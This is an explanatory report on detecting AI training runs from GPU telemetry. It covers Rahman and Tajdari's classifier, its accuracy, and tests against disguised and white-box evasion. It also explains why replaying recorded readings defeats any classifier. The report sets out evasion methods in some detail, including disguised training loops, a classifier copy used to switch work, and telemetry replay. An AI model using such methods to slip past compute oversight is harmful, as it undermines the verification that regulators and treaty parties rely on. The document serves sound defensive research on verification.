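# Trust assumptions in hardware monitoring of AI compute

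## Background: what the counters are and what a monitor is asked to decide

Hardware monitoring of AI compute means working out what AI chips are doing from measurements of the chips themselves, such as power draw and memory use, without looking at the code or data that runs on them. Policy researchers are interested in it because the most capable AI systems come from very large training runs, and a rule about training runs needs some way to tell when one is under way. In published tests, software that reads these measurements has distinguished training from other work with about 98 percent accuracy. A trust assumption is something that the monitor does not check but that must be true for such a figure to be meaningful, for example, that the readings came from the chip.

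### Training and inference

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Chipmakers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit neural networks because these mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Some of those numbers are the network's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Training aims to find good values for the weights.

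Inference runs a model without changing its weights. An input, such as text split into short fragments called tokens, enters the first layer. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights and passes the result to the next, until the last layer produces a prediction. This process is called the forward pass.

Training also starts with a forward pass, but the software then compares the prediction with the right answer and computes the error, called the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These values are the gradient. Finally, the weight update shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

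The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its weight matrix W by its input x to get y = Wx. The backward pass starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and needs two products, each taking about as many operations as Wx. The first, gxᵀ, is the gradient for the layer's weights, and the second, Wᵀg, is passed back to the previous layer. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times the arithmetic of running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the additional operations use additional energy.

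Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but a monitor that reads only power and memory cannot measure how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip that runs inference on three times as much text does roughly the same arithmetic as one that trains. High energy use alone therefore doesn't show which of the two a chip is doing, and the monitor has to use the pattern of the readings over time.

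In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected that year's frontier training runs to share a pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic among them and little traffic to the outside internet. Other jobs that change weights can look different. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model on a smaller dataset, can be a small job, but Rahman and Tajdari still count it as training. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because one job alternates between inference and training, as the model generates answers and then learns from their scores.

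### Two kinds of counter

In this report, a counter is any number that a chip or its firmware records about its own activity or physical state, including measurements such as temperature that are not counts. Telemetry is a series of counter readings taken over time and passed to a monitor.

The first kind of counter is slow and mostly physical. On NVIDIA chips, programs read it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) is an interface for monitoring and managing the state of the company's GPUs. The familiar command-line tool nvidia-smi runs on top of it. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine NVML signals once a second. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi explains what each value means:

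| Signal | Unit | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of the last sample period in which at least one program was running on the chip |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of the last sample period in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much of that memory is occupied |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power of the entire board |
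| Temperature | °C | Temperature of the GPU core |
| SM clock | MHz | Current speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | MHz | Current speed of the memory |
| PCIe TX | MB/s | Data leaving the GPU over the PCIe bus, its link to the host computer, in the past 20 milliseconds |
| PCIe RX | MB/s | Data arriving at the GPU over the same link, in the past 20 milliseconds |

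The two utilization signals are easy to misread. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of time the GPU was running any program, over a period between a sixth of a second and one second. It does not measure how much of the chip is busy, so a small program that runs continuously on one part of the chip gives a reading of 100 percent. Memory utilization is also a percentage of time, so it can be near zero even when the memory is full.

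NVML offers much more than these nine values. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* includes functions for memory errors and for the processes running on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari used only signals that give no access to a customer's code, weights or training data, and that any NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation can supply without a measurable slowdown. None of the nine covers traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server. DCGM, a separate NVIDIA monitoring tool, provides those readings.

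The second kind, performance counters, are much finer-grained. They record events inside the processor, such as the number of instructions executed or the data moved to and from memory, and a profiling tool can tie them to each small program, or kernel, that the GPU runs. They provide richer evidence, but reading them can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari give the example of WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues for verifying inference, which uses 24 counters per kernel. They put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a monitored job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The profiler behind those figures is a debugging tool that wasn't designed for continuous use, so the overhead comes from this way of reading the counters and may not be inherent to the counters themselves. Still, no data center would accept that overhead around the clock, which is the practical reason for using the slow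 signals.

### Who wants the answer

Most of the interest in hardware monitoring comes from proposals to regulate large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists rules that a government could impose on these runs: requiring developers to report them, requiring approval, banning them outright, or requiring safety measures in the resulting model. Training is a convenient point to intervene because it needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and that many chips are hard to hide. After training, anyone with the model's weights can copy them undetectably and may be able to run the model on consumer hardware.

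Shavit compared the problem with uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration, so an inspector needs to know more than where they are. Similarly, a register of AI chips and their locations does not show what work the chips do.

The United States had a rule of this type from October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 took effect, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the federal government. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would need around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days. In 2026, after the order was gone, Rahman and Tajdari still described the ability to detect training as key to many governance proposals.

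Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to do much of this work. A provider already knows who its customers are, how many chips each one rents, and for how long, because it has to bill them. It could keep these records for regulators, check what customers declare about their workloads, and cut off those who break the rules. Billing records are also very hard for a customer to falsify, but they give only an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. A customer who rented 60,000 chips for 90 days could have trained a model above the threshold, or spent the whole time answering users' questions with an existing one. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to classify the workload, which requires readings from the machines. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues learned that such data is often already available, because providers use it to tune their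 services.

Classification also matters for catching customers who split a training run among several providers so that no single provider sees a reportable amount of compute. Linking the pieces requires each provider to recognize its own piece as training.

Between states, the stakes are higher and there is less goodwill. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. They describe six largely independent ways of checking: security features built into the chips, two types of external device, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that, as Rahman and Tajdari summarize it, would restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds and allow inference. Legality could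 then depend on whether chips are used for training or inference, and the same chips in the same building could switch from legal to illegal use within a day.

### How to score the answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each item it receives to a category. Here each item is a window, a short stretch of telemetry. Reading nine signals once a second for thirty seconds gives a window of 270 numbers, and the classifier decides whether they came from training.

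Suppose that a tester gives a classifier 1,000 windows and already knows what the chip was doing in each. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted work | 27 | 873 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of training windows that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted windows that it wrongly flags, here 27 of 900, or 3 percent. Accuracy is the share of all windows that it classifies correctly, here 963 (90 plus 873) of 1,000, or 96.3 percent.

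People quote accuracy, but it is the least informative of these figures. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 90 percent, because 900 of the 1,000 windows are permitted work, yet it would catch no training. Accuracy also depends on the mix of work in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows were training and both error rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise slightly, to about 97 percent, but about 30 of the monitor's roughly 39 flags would be false.

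Even a small error rate also produces many false flags over time. One chip doing only permitted work for 90 days produces 259,200 windows of 30 seconds each, and a false-positive rate of 3 percent would flag nearly 7,800 of them. A verifier could not act on single windows at that rate and would have to look for a run of flags over hours or across many chips. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice, given what can follow when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

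The user of a monitor can partly choose the balance between missed training and false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a window is training, and the user sets the probability at which the monitor raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider with paying customers would probably set a higher one.

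### Verifier, operator and tenant

Hardware monitoring involves three parties. The verifier wants to know what the chips are doing, and may be a regulator, an inspector or a cloud provider. The operator owns or runs the machines and controls their software. The tenant rents computing time from an operator.

One company can hold two of these roles. A cloud provider that checks on its customers is both operator and verifier, and it can be fairly confident in the readings because they pass through software it controls. The tenant chooses which programs to run, so it can try to make training look like something else, but it has no control over the operating system, the virtualization layer or the hardware. When a regulator checks on the cloud provider, the provider runs the software that delivers the evidence, so it could forge the readings without having to disguise the workload. The provider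 is also not always a neutral intermediary. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do.

Shavit assumes that the party under inspection is a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. Against such an adversary, a monitor's weak points matter more than its average performance. A tester who runs known workloads on machines they control faces no such adversary unless they play the part themselves, so a classifier's test score may not reflect how well the monitor works in use.

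## How a telemetry classifier is built and how accurate it is

The 98 percent figure comes from a study that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 and presented at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They used only the nine slow NVML signals. They built a classifier and then wrote training programs meant to get past it, so their results cover deliberate evasion as well as ordinary work.

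### The recorded runs

Rahman and Tajdari ran known programs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-center chip with 192 GB. Because they chose the programs, they knew the right label for every reading. They made 1,404 runs:

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, small language models, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs |
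| Disguised training | 421 | Training programs altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image classification, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, an idle GPU |

Disguised programs account for almost half of the training runs. The runs averaged five GPU-minutes each and totaled about 117 GPU-hours, whereas a frontier training run lasts weeks or months. The paper gives inconsistent totals for the number of distinct programs, ranging from 149 to 162, but its run counts add up.

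### Why a single threshold fails

The simplest monitor would apply a fixed rule to one quantity, such as arithmetic intensity. This is the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It is usually high during training, but it is low when a chatbot writes an answer for one user, because the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token.

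A short calculation shows the trouble with this rule. Suppose that a layer has an n × n weight matrix, stored at two bytes per weight, and processes b tokens together. The layer needs about 2n²b operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Reading the weights moves 2n² bytes. As long as b is much smaller than n, the weights make up most of the memory traffic, so the arithmetic intensity is roughly

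2n²b / 2n² = b operations per byte.

Arithmetic intensity therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the chip processes at once, not on whether the weights change afterwards. Inference can also process many inputs at once. A language model processes a long prompt all at once, in a stage called prefill, before it writes its answer token by token, and an image classifier can process many pictures together.

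Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of data-center GPU, the H100 NVL. The arithmetic intensity of 101 of them (35.3 percent) fell within training's range, and prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. They had picked the configurations as corner cases, so the 35.3 percent does not estimate how much real inference a fixed rule would flag. But the overlap means that no threshold on arithmetic intensity can separate training from other work, and their classifier also uses changes in the signals over time.

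### From readings to features

Software cuts each run into windows and calculates 166 summary values, called features, for each window. The classifier takes these features as input, not the raw readings. The main results use 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds.

Most of the features (117) are 13 basic statistics computed for each of the nine signals. They include the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. These statistics capture how high a signal is and how much it varies, but they ignore the order of the thirty readings in a window.

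Another 15 features do depend on order. They measure autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For readings x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs from t = 1 to n − k and the lower one from 1 to n. Suppose that a chip's power draw dips every five seconds because the job repeats a five-second cycle. The power at any moment then resembles the power five seconds earlier, and r₅ is high. If the power varies at random, r₅ is close to zero. Rahman and Tajdari calculate this for GPU utilization, power and memory use, at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

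The remaining 34 features are more specialized. Some combine signals, such as the ratio of power to utilization. Others track how fast memory use grows, what share of time the chip is idle, or how strongly power draw follows a regular cycle. During the study, Rahman and Tajdari added features for total energy and the correlation between power and memory use, because they expected an evader to have trouble suppressing these without giving up on training.

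Readings taken once a second cannot properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds, and many training loops are faster than that. For these loops, the classifier has to rely on slower rhythms and average levels.

### The random forest

The classifier is a random forest, a standard method that averages the estimates of many decision trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold (for example, whether the standard deviation of the power draw is above 20 watts), and each result determines the next comparison. The path ends at a small group of labelled examples that followed the same path. The tree's estimate for the new window is the share of those examples that were AI training.

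A single decision tree tends to fit quirks of its training examples. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging trees that differ at random. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees and limited each split to about a dozen of the 166 features, picked at random. The average of the trees' outputs gives the probability that a window of telemetry comes from training.

The random forest was 98.21 percent accurate, and three other methods were tested on the same 30-second windows. XGBoost, which also uses trees, reached 98.14 percent, so the choice of a random forest doesn't seem critical. A support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between the two classes, reached 96.19 percent. Logistic regression reached only 89.81 percent. It adds up the features using a fixed weight for each, so it cannot represent a rule such as "steady power suggests training, but only if memory use is flat."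 Its lower accuracy suggests that combinations of features carry much of the information.

For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari propose two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to decide whether the work is machine learning. If it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference, without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on the chip and the model, so a forest that relied on them could end up identifying particular hardware instead of the type of work.

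### What the 98.21 percent measures

Rahman and Tajdari scored the forest by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, built the forest from four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group. Neighboring windows share half of their readings, so a random split would have put near copies of the test windows among the training examples and inflated the score.

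Accuracy was 98.21 percent, plus or minus 0.84 percentage points. The detection rate was 98.90 percent and the false-positive rate was 3.06 percent. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 97.39 percent. Window length made little difference. Accuracy was still 98.15 percent with only five seconds of readings.

The detection and false-positive rates are probably per window, because a note on the accuracy figure counts 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. But the paper describes them as predictions for "held-out runs," which could mean one verdict per run. The rates can't settle the question because they imply different shares of training among the test items. The precision figure implies about 54 percent and the accuracy figure about 65 percent, while the true share among runs was 62 percent. Averaging each rate over five groups could produce a mismatch of that size.

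Whether the rates are per window or per run makes a big difference in practice. If the false positives are spread evenly over all permitted work, waiting for many consecutive flags would remove nearly all of them. If they come from a few inference programs that resemble training the whole time, the monitor would flag those programs hour after hour, and waiting would not help. Rahman and Tajdari report no false-positive rate for whole runs, so either could be true.

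The 98.21 percent figure covers both ordinary and disguised runs. Only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so a test on 1,396 runs must include nearly all of the disguised ones. The classifier paper's abstract also describes the figure as covering the whole collection. For most disguised runs in the test, the classifier's examples would have included other runs with the same disguise. Gargiulo (2026), in *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical*, misreads the figure as the result for an operator acting in good faith, although the classifier paper does present it as a baseline from before the contest with evaders.

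Rahman and Tajdari report 100 percent accuracy on new runs of undisguised work from any of the nine GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, because false positives can come only from permitted work, and none of the permitted work was disguised. One possible explanation is that they built the forest behind the 100 percent figure without disguised examples. Including examples of training that resembles inference could make a forest more likely to flag real inference, so detecting disguised training may lead to more false alarms.

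Another weakness of cross-validation by run is that the training examples usually included other runs of the program being tested, because Rahman and Tajdari ran the same programs many times. In a harder test on undisguised work, they held out every run of one program at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6 percent. That figure is probably closer to what a verifier should expect from unfamiliar but honest customers.

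### Transfer to new GPU models

A verifier would also encounter chips newer than those used to build its classifier. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn, built the classifier from the other eight, and tested it on the one held out. Accuracy was 100 percent for eight of the nine. For the B200, the paper gives 99.80 percent in its results table and 99.4 percent in its text.

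Classifiers built on examples from only one GPU model were much less accurate. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when a classifier built on one data-center chip was used on another, but a classifier built on a consumer chip often classified fewer than half of the windows correctly on data-center chips. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant for governance because a regulator could collect examples from many GPU models, which seems reasonable.

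The test with eight models provides less evidence about entirely new generations of chip, because for most of the nine, the examples included a close relative. The B200, for instance, belongs to the same generation as two consumer cards in the study. Only the laptop chip had no relative from its own generation. The classifier scored 100 percent on it, but it is the chip that matters least to a regulator.

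### Results against disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote 20 families of disguised training programs. In each round, they tested the new disguises on the existing classifier, then added them to its examples and rebuilt it. In every round, the rebuilt classifier detected 100 percent of the disguises it had examples of.

They also ran a held-out strategy test, leaving one family out of the examples and measuring how much of it the classifier still detected. The table gives the range of detection rates in each round, before the rebuilding and in the held-out test:

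| Round | Broad category of disguise | Existing classifier | Held-out strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
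| 5 | White-box: the evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the held-out test, the mean detection rate was 95.2 percent for the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2 percent when the two white-box families were included. Both means weight each family equally. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90 percent, and the lowest rate, for a white-box family, was 42.6 percent. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a mean of 98.2 percent over all 20 families, but that figure is the cross-validation accuracy.

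These rates do not measure false alarms. A held-out family contains only training workloads, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 percent. The false-positive rate has to come from the main test.

The held-out disguises may also have been only partly new to the classifier. The four multi-GPU families are variants of one another and of single-GPU families from round 3, so leaving one out still leaves close variants among the examples. When the round 4 disguises were new, the existing classifier detected as little as 71 percent of one multi-GPU workload. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the good multi-GPU results partly to the distinctive traffic between chips, including over NVLink. None of the nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could have detected it only indirectly, perhaps through changes in power while a chip waits for the others.

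The column for the existing classifier is arguably the better guide to how a monitor already in service would perform against a new disguise. Rebuilding the classifier requires labelled examples of that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari always had them because they wrote the disguises themselves. A real verifier would first have to discover the hidden training by some other means, such as a whistleblower.

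### Is a white-box evader the exception or the rule?

In round 5, the evader had full access to the classifier from the previous round. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. On that view, the white-box results are a stress test, and 95.2 percent is a fairer summary of how the monitor would perform.

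Gargiulo (2026), in *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, rejects the comparison for agreements between states, because countries that distrust each other will not accept verdicts from a program they cannot inspect. Each side would receive the classifier as a condition of the agreement and would not need to steal it. Gargiulo therefore treats white-box evasion as the normal case and argues that a monitor should depend on physical effects that are hard to fake, not on the secrecy of its method.

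Which view applies depends largely on who runs the monitor. A cloud provider can keep its classifier secret from its customers, so an evader has to guess how it works. Parties to a treaty probably can't keep theirs secret. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so anyone can already study that one.

If Gargiulo is right about treaties, even 42.6 percent may be too optimistic. The white-box evader had studied the round 4 classifier, but the held-out test used a later one built with examples of other white-box attacks. A treaty party would know the classifier in use. The closest test in the study ran the white-box disguises against the round 4 classifier itself, and detection fell as low as 6 percent. Rebuilding the classifier improved detection, but a treaty party would receive the rebuilt version too. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one white-box round,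 and they leave open whether more rounds would produce a robust classifier or whether an evader with full access can always avoid detection.

Two facts make this result less severe. First, the worst family used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Hiding such a job is very different from hiding the months of work that produce a frontier model. Second, in the other white-box family, which trained the full model, the classifier detected 87.4 percent in the held-out test.

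Cost may also deter evasion. Because training uses additional energy, Rahman and Tajdari expect that an evader would have to train more slowly, which would be uneconomic at frontier scale. Gargiulo accepts this for companies but doubts that it would stop someone preparing for catastrophic misuse, who could "pay" and "wait." He would like researchers to measure the penalty for evasion in a standard way so that they can use it to compare monitors.

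Gargiulo also suggests a compromise between secrecy and openness, in which the algorithm is public but the measurement times and the choice of samples are secret and change with each audit. An evader could then study the classifier but would not know when it was running. Nobody has tested this approach against these disguises, so how much it would help is unclear, and it would do little against a disguise an evader can keep up permanently.

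### Limits of the test

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, all in one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training spreads over thousands of machines linked by other kinds of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain recognizable because the chips have to exchange so much data, but they have not tested this. They used only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, not Google's TPUs or chips from AMD, Huawei or Amazon.

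The disguises are also limited, because Rahman and Tajdari wrote all of them in PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, and did not try custom low-level GPU code. A well-funded evader could write such code, which might control the chip's behavior more finely. Twenty families are many for one study, but they include only disguises that two researchers thought of. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that no evader would tamper with the readings.

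The permitted work also covered a narrow range. Rahman and Tajdari list inference servers with many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics among the missing workloads. The inference servers are probably the most important gap, because a large AI company's chips serve many users at once when they aren't training. Such a server also processes many tokens together, which is when inference most resembles training. The false-positive rate in a real data center could therefore be well above 3.06 percent, though it could also be lower.

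Better data would help with several of these problems, but it is hard to get. In his post on open telemetry, Gargiulo notes that AI companies probably won't share labelled readings from their large clusters, and that the independent researchers who would share such readings don't have large clusters. He proposes starting with publicly funded projects. Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, is used to train the open model Apertus, and its operators could publish correctly labelled telemetry. Researchers could then test the classifier at a realistic scale, though only on an operator with no reason to disguise its workloads.

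### Two related systems

Rahman and Tajdari compare their classifier with WAVE, which uses fine-grained performance counters and slows a job heavily. They say WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but that the results are not directly comparable because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference. The system presented in *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) seems to have a rather different purpose, since the accompanying public code (sept-usc's *Wave*) checks claims about a model's size.

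One check is whether a model is at least a claimed size, which would matter to a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the provider is running a smaller one. Another is whether a model is at most a claimed size. In both cases the software searches for model dimensions that would break the claimed limit and still fit the counter readings. The tests use readings from an H100 and two consumer GPUs, and set the claimed limit at 0.75 or 1.25 times the true size so that the right answer is known in advance. Performance counters can therefore be used to check a model's size, which nine readings a second probably can't, but not to tell whether a chip is training.

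*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the same 2026 workshop, addresses a problem closer to Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses a one-class method, which needs examples of only one kind of workload. The researchers recorded GPU power at high frequency and built a reference from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models. They then measured how far other workloads were from that reference. Training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, were close to it even though the reference included no Qwen runs. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were farther away. The training of BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary.

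This experiment used a single GPU and no disguised workloads. The method is appealing because the verifier doesn't have to collect examples of every permitted program, which is where Rahman and Tajdari's data is thinnest. It seems better suited to confirming a declared training run than to finding a hidden one. An operator who says a cluster is training a language model can show that its power trace resembles the reference. The method is weaker against an operator who denies training, because a trace far from the reference could come from permitted work or from training in an unfamiliar form.

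## Why the accuracy figure depends on genuine readings

Rahman and Tajdari measured all their detection rates on machines whose readings nobody had altered. They acknowledge that their result "only holds if the counters themselves are trustworthy." Tampering with the readings can leave the monitor with almost no ability to detect training.

### From workload to verdict

A verdict about a chip comes at the end of a chain:

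true workload → physical state of the chip → reported reading → verdict

The workload determines how much current the chip draws, how full its memory is and how warm it gets. Sensors and firmware turn that physical state into numbers, and other software passes the numbers to the monitor. The classifier then uses them to label the workload.

Rahman and Tajdari could compare the verdict with the true workload, but they ran the machines themselves and had no reason to interfere with the readings. They therefore estimated the probability of a flag given that the chip is training and the readings are genuine. A regulator wants the probability of a flag given only that the chip is training. The two probabilities are equal if the readings are always genuine, but otherwise they can be very different.

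They checked part of the middle of the chain by comparing the power that NVML reported on a desktop computer with the power that a smart plug measured at the wall. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each additional watt in the NVML reading corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall. This is good evidence that the power reading is reasonable when nobody interferes with it, but the comparison did not test what happens when an operator does. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), anyone with administrator-level control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

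### How replay lowers the detection rate

A forged reading is a reported value that did not come from measuring the chip at the stated time. An operator could invent values, but replaying genuine ones is probably easier. The operator records readings while the chip does permitted work, then sends them as current data while the chip trains a model. The replayed values look realistic because a real chip produced them.

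Control engineers have long worried about the same attack on industrial plants. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) explains that an attacker who takes over a sensor and records its readings for a while needs no detailed knowledge of the plant or its control system. Similarly, someone who replays GPU telemetry doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

The effect on the detection rate is simple to calculate. Let q be the share of training windows that carry replayed readings. The classifier flags the genuine windows at its normal detection rate, 98.9 percent. The replayed windows contain readings from permitted work, so it flags them at its false-positive rate, 3.06 percent. The overall detection rate is then

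D(q) = (1 − q) × 0.989 + q × 0.0306

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so for one chip that trains all day:

| Share of windows replayed | Detection rate | Expected flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 2,848 |
| 10% | 89.3% | 2,572 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 1,468 |
| 90% | 12.6% | 364 |
| 100% | 3.06% | 88 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that the published rates are per window, which is likely but not certain, and that the recording is typical of permitted work. An operator could evade detection more often by running the classifier on many recordings and replaying only those it does not flag. The second term of the formula would then be zero, and so would the detection rate at q = 1.

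Replaying only some of the readings gives an operator little protection. Even if 90 percent are replayed, the chip produces about four times as many flags as a chip that does only permitted work, and a verifier who watched for long enough would notice. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show the value of collecting evidence over time in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated the power draw of data centers in which the operator disguised training by varying the amount of work in each step. Their detector scored five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, and a second test combined the evidence over a day.

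Under one disguise, the detector flagged the hardest runs in only 8 to 20 percent of windows, yet the combined test caught every run within six hours. Under another, 13 percent of runs went undetected for the whole day. For nearly all of these, the evidence did not accumulate on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. A complete replay puts every training run in that position, because a chip that is training produces the same 88 flags a day as one that isn't.

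### Why a better classifier does not help

Suppose that an operator sends readings from the same stock of permitted recordings no matter what the chip is doing. Write R for the readings that arrive in a window, and Y for the true work, with Y = 1 for training and Y = 0 for permitted work. Since the choice of recording doesn't depend on the work, R has the same distribution in both cases:

P(R | Y = 1) = P(R | Y = 0)

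Any classifier is a function f that takes the readings and returns either a flag or no flag. If the readings have the same distribution in both cases, so does the output:

P(f(R) = flag | Y = 1) = P(f(R) = flag | Y = 0)

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-positive rate. They are equal for every possible f, so the verifier could detect 99 percent of training only by also flagging 99 percent of permitted work. A larger forest or a neural network wouldn't change this, because it would still be a function of R. Adding more counters wouldn't help if the operator can replay those too. Retraining wouldn't help either, because the new examples labelled "training" would contain the same numbers as those labelled "permitted." Gargiulo and Kulp also conclude that "no amount of classifier hardening can detect it."

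The argument requires the forged readings to be fully independent of the work, but a careless forger might not achieve this. A short recording played in a loop repeats exactly, and the temperature may jump where it restarts. A verifier could search for such clues, but they would expose only poor forgeries, and an operator could avoid many of them by making longer recordings.

Control engineers have a more reliable answer called physical watermarking, in which the defender adds a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) explains that genuine measurements should show the effect of that signal, and a statistical test can detect its absence when an attacker has substituted false measurements. This works because the attacker could not have known the signal when making the recording.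 However, the added signal makes control of the plant less efficient. For GPU telemetry, the equivalent is to make each reading depend on something the verifier has only just chosen. One of Rahman and Tajdari's proposals does this by tying signed readings to a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier.

Disguised training differs from replayed readings because its readings are genuine. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box attacks, the evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the job. The job trained while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 0.30, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose. The readings still depended on what the chip was doing, so the classifier could learn from examples of the disguise, and after retraining it detected all of them. The evader also lost training time with every switch, whereas an operator who replays readings can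 train at full speed.

In principle, a disguise could also be so good that the readings carry no information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that two different workloads can draw exactly the same power over time. Even so, a forger only has to send false numbers, while an evader who uses a disguise has to produce the misleading readings physically, on the chip that is also doing the training.

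### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari are optimistic about the long term mainly because training needs more energy than inference on the same tokens. They speculate that energy will become more important to the classifier as evaders learn to defeat its other features.

The energy needed for training constrains the chip, but not what the software reports. A chip that needs 650 watts to train will draw 650 watts whatever its operator wants, but the driver could still report 300. The energy argument supports the claim that genuine readings from training would look different from readings of lighter work, but it gives no reason to believe that the readings are genuine. A separate electricity meter might expose an operator who reports far too little energy, but the operator could replay readings from a demanding inference job that uses about as much energy as the training.

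Energy is also a fairly weak constraint even when nobody can forge the meter's readings. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much undeclared computing an operator could hide behind declared work if the verifier had a perfect power meter. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format and the values being multiplied. An operator can therefore do the declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for undeclared computing.

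In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) This is an upper bound that a real schedule may not reach, but one schedule constructed for the study hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. When the verifier had further powers, such as re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059 in the most restrictive case. So energy can be useful evidence, but mainly in combination with other information. The study covered the amount of computing, not its type, so it doesn't show that a classifier that also uses patterns over time would fail.

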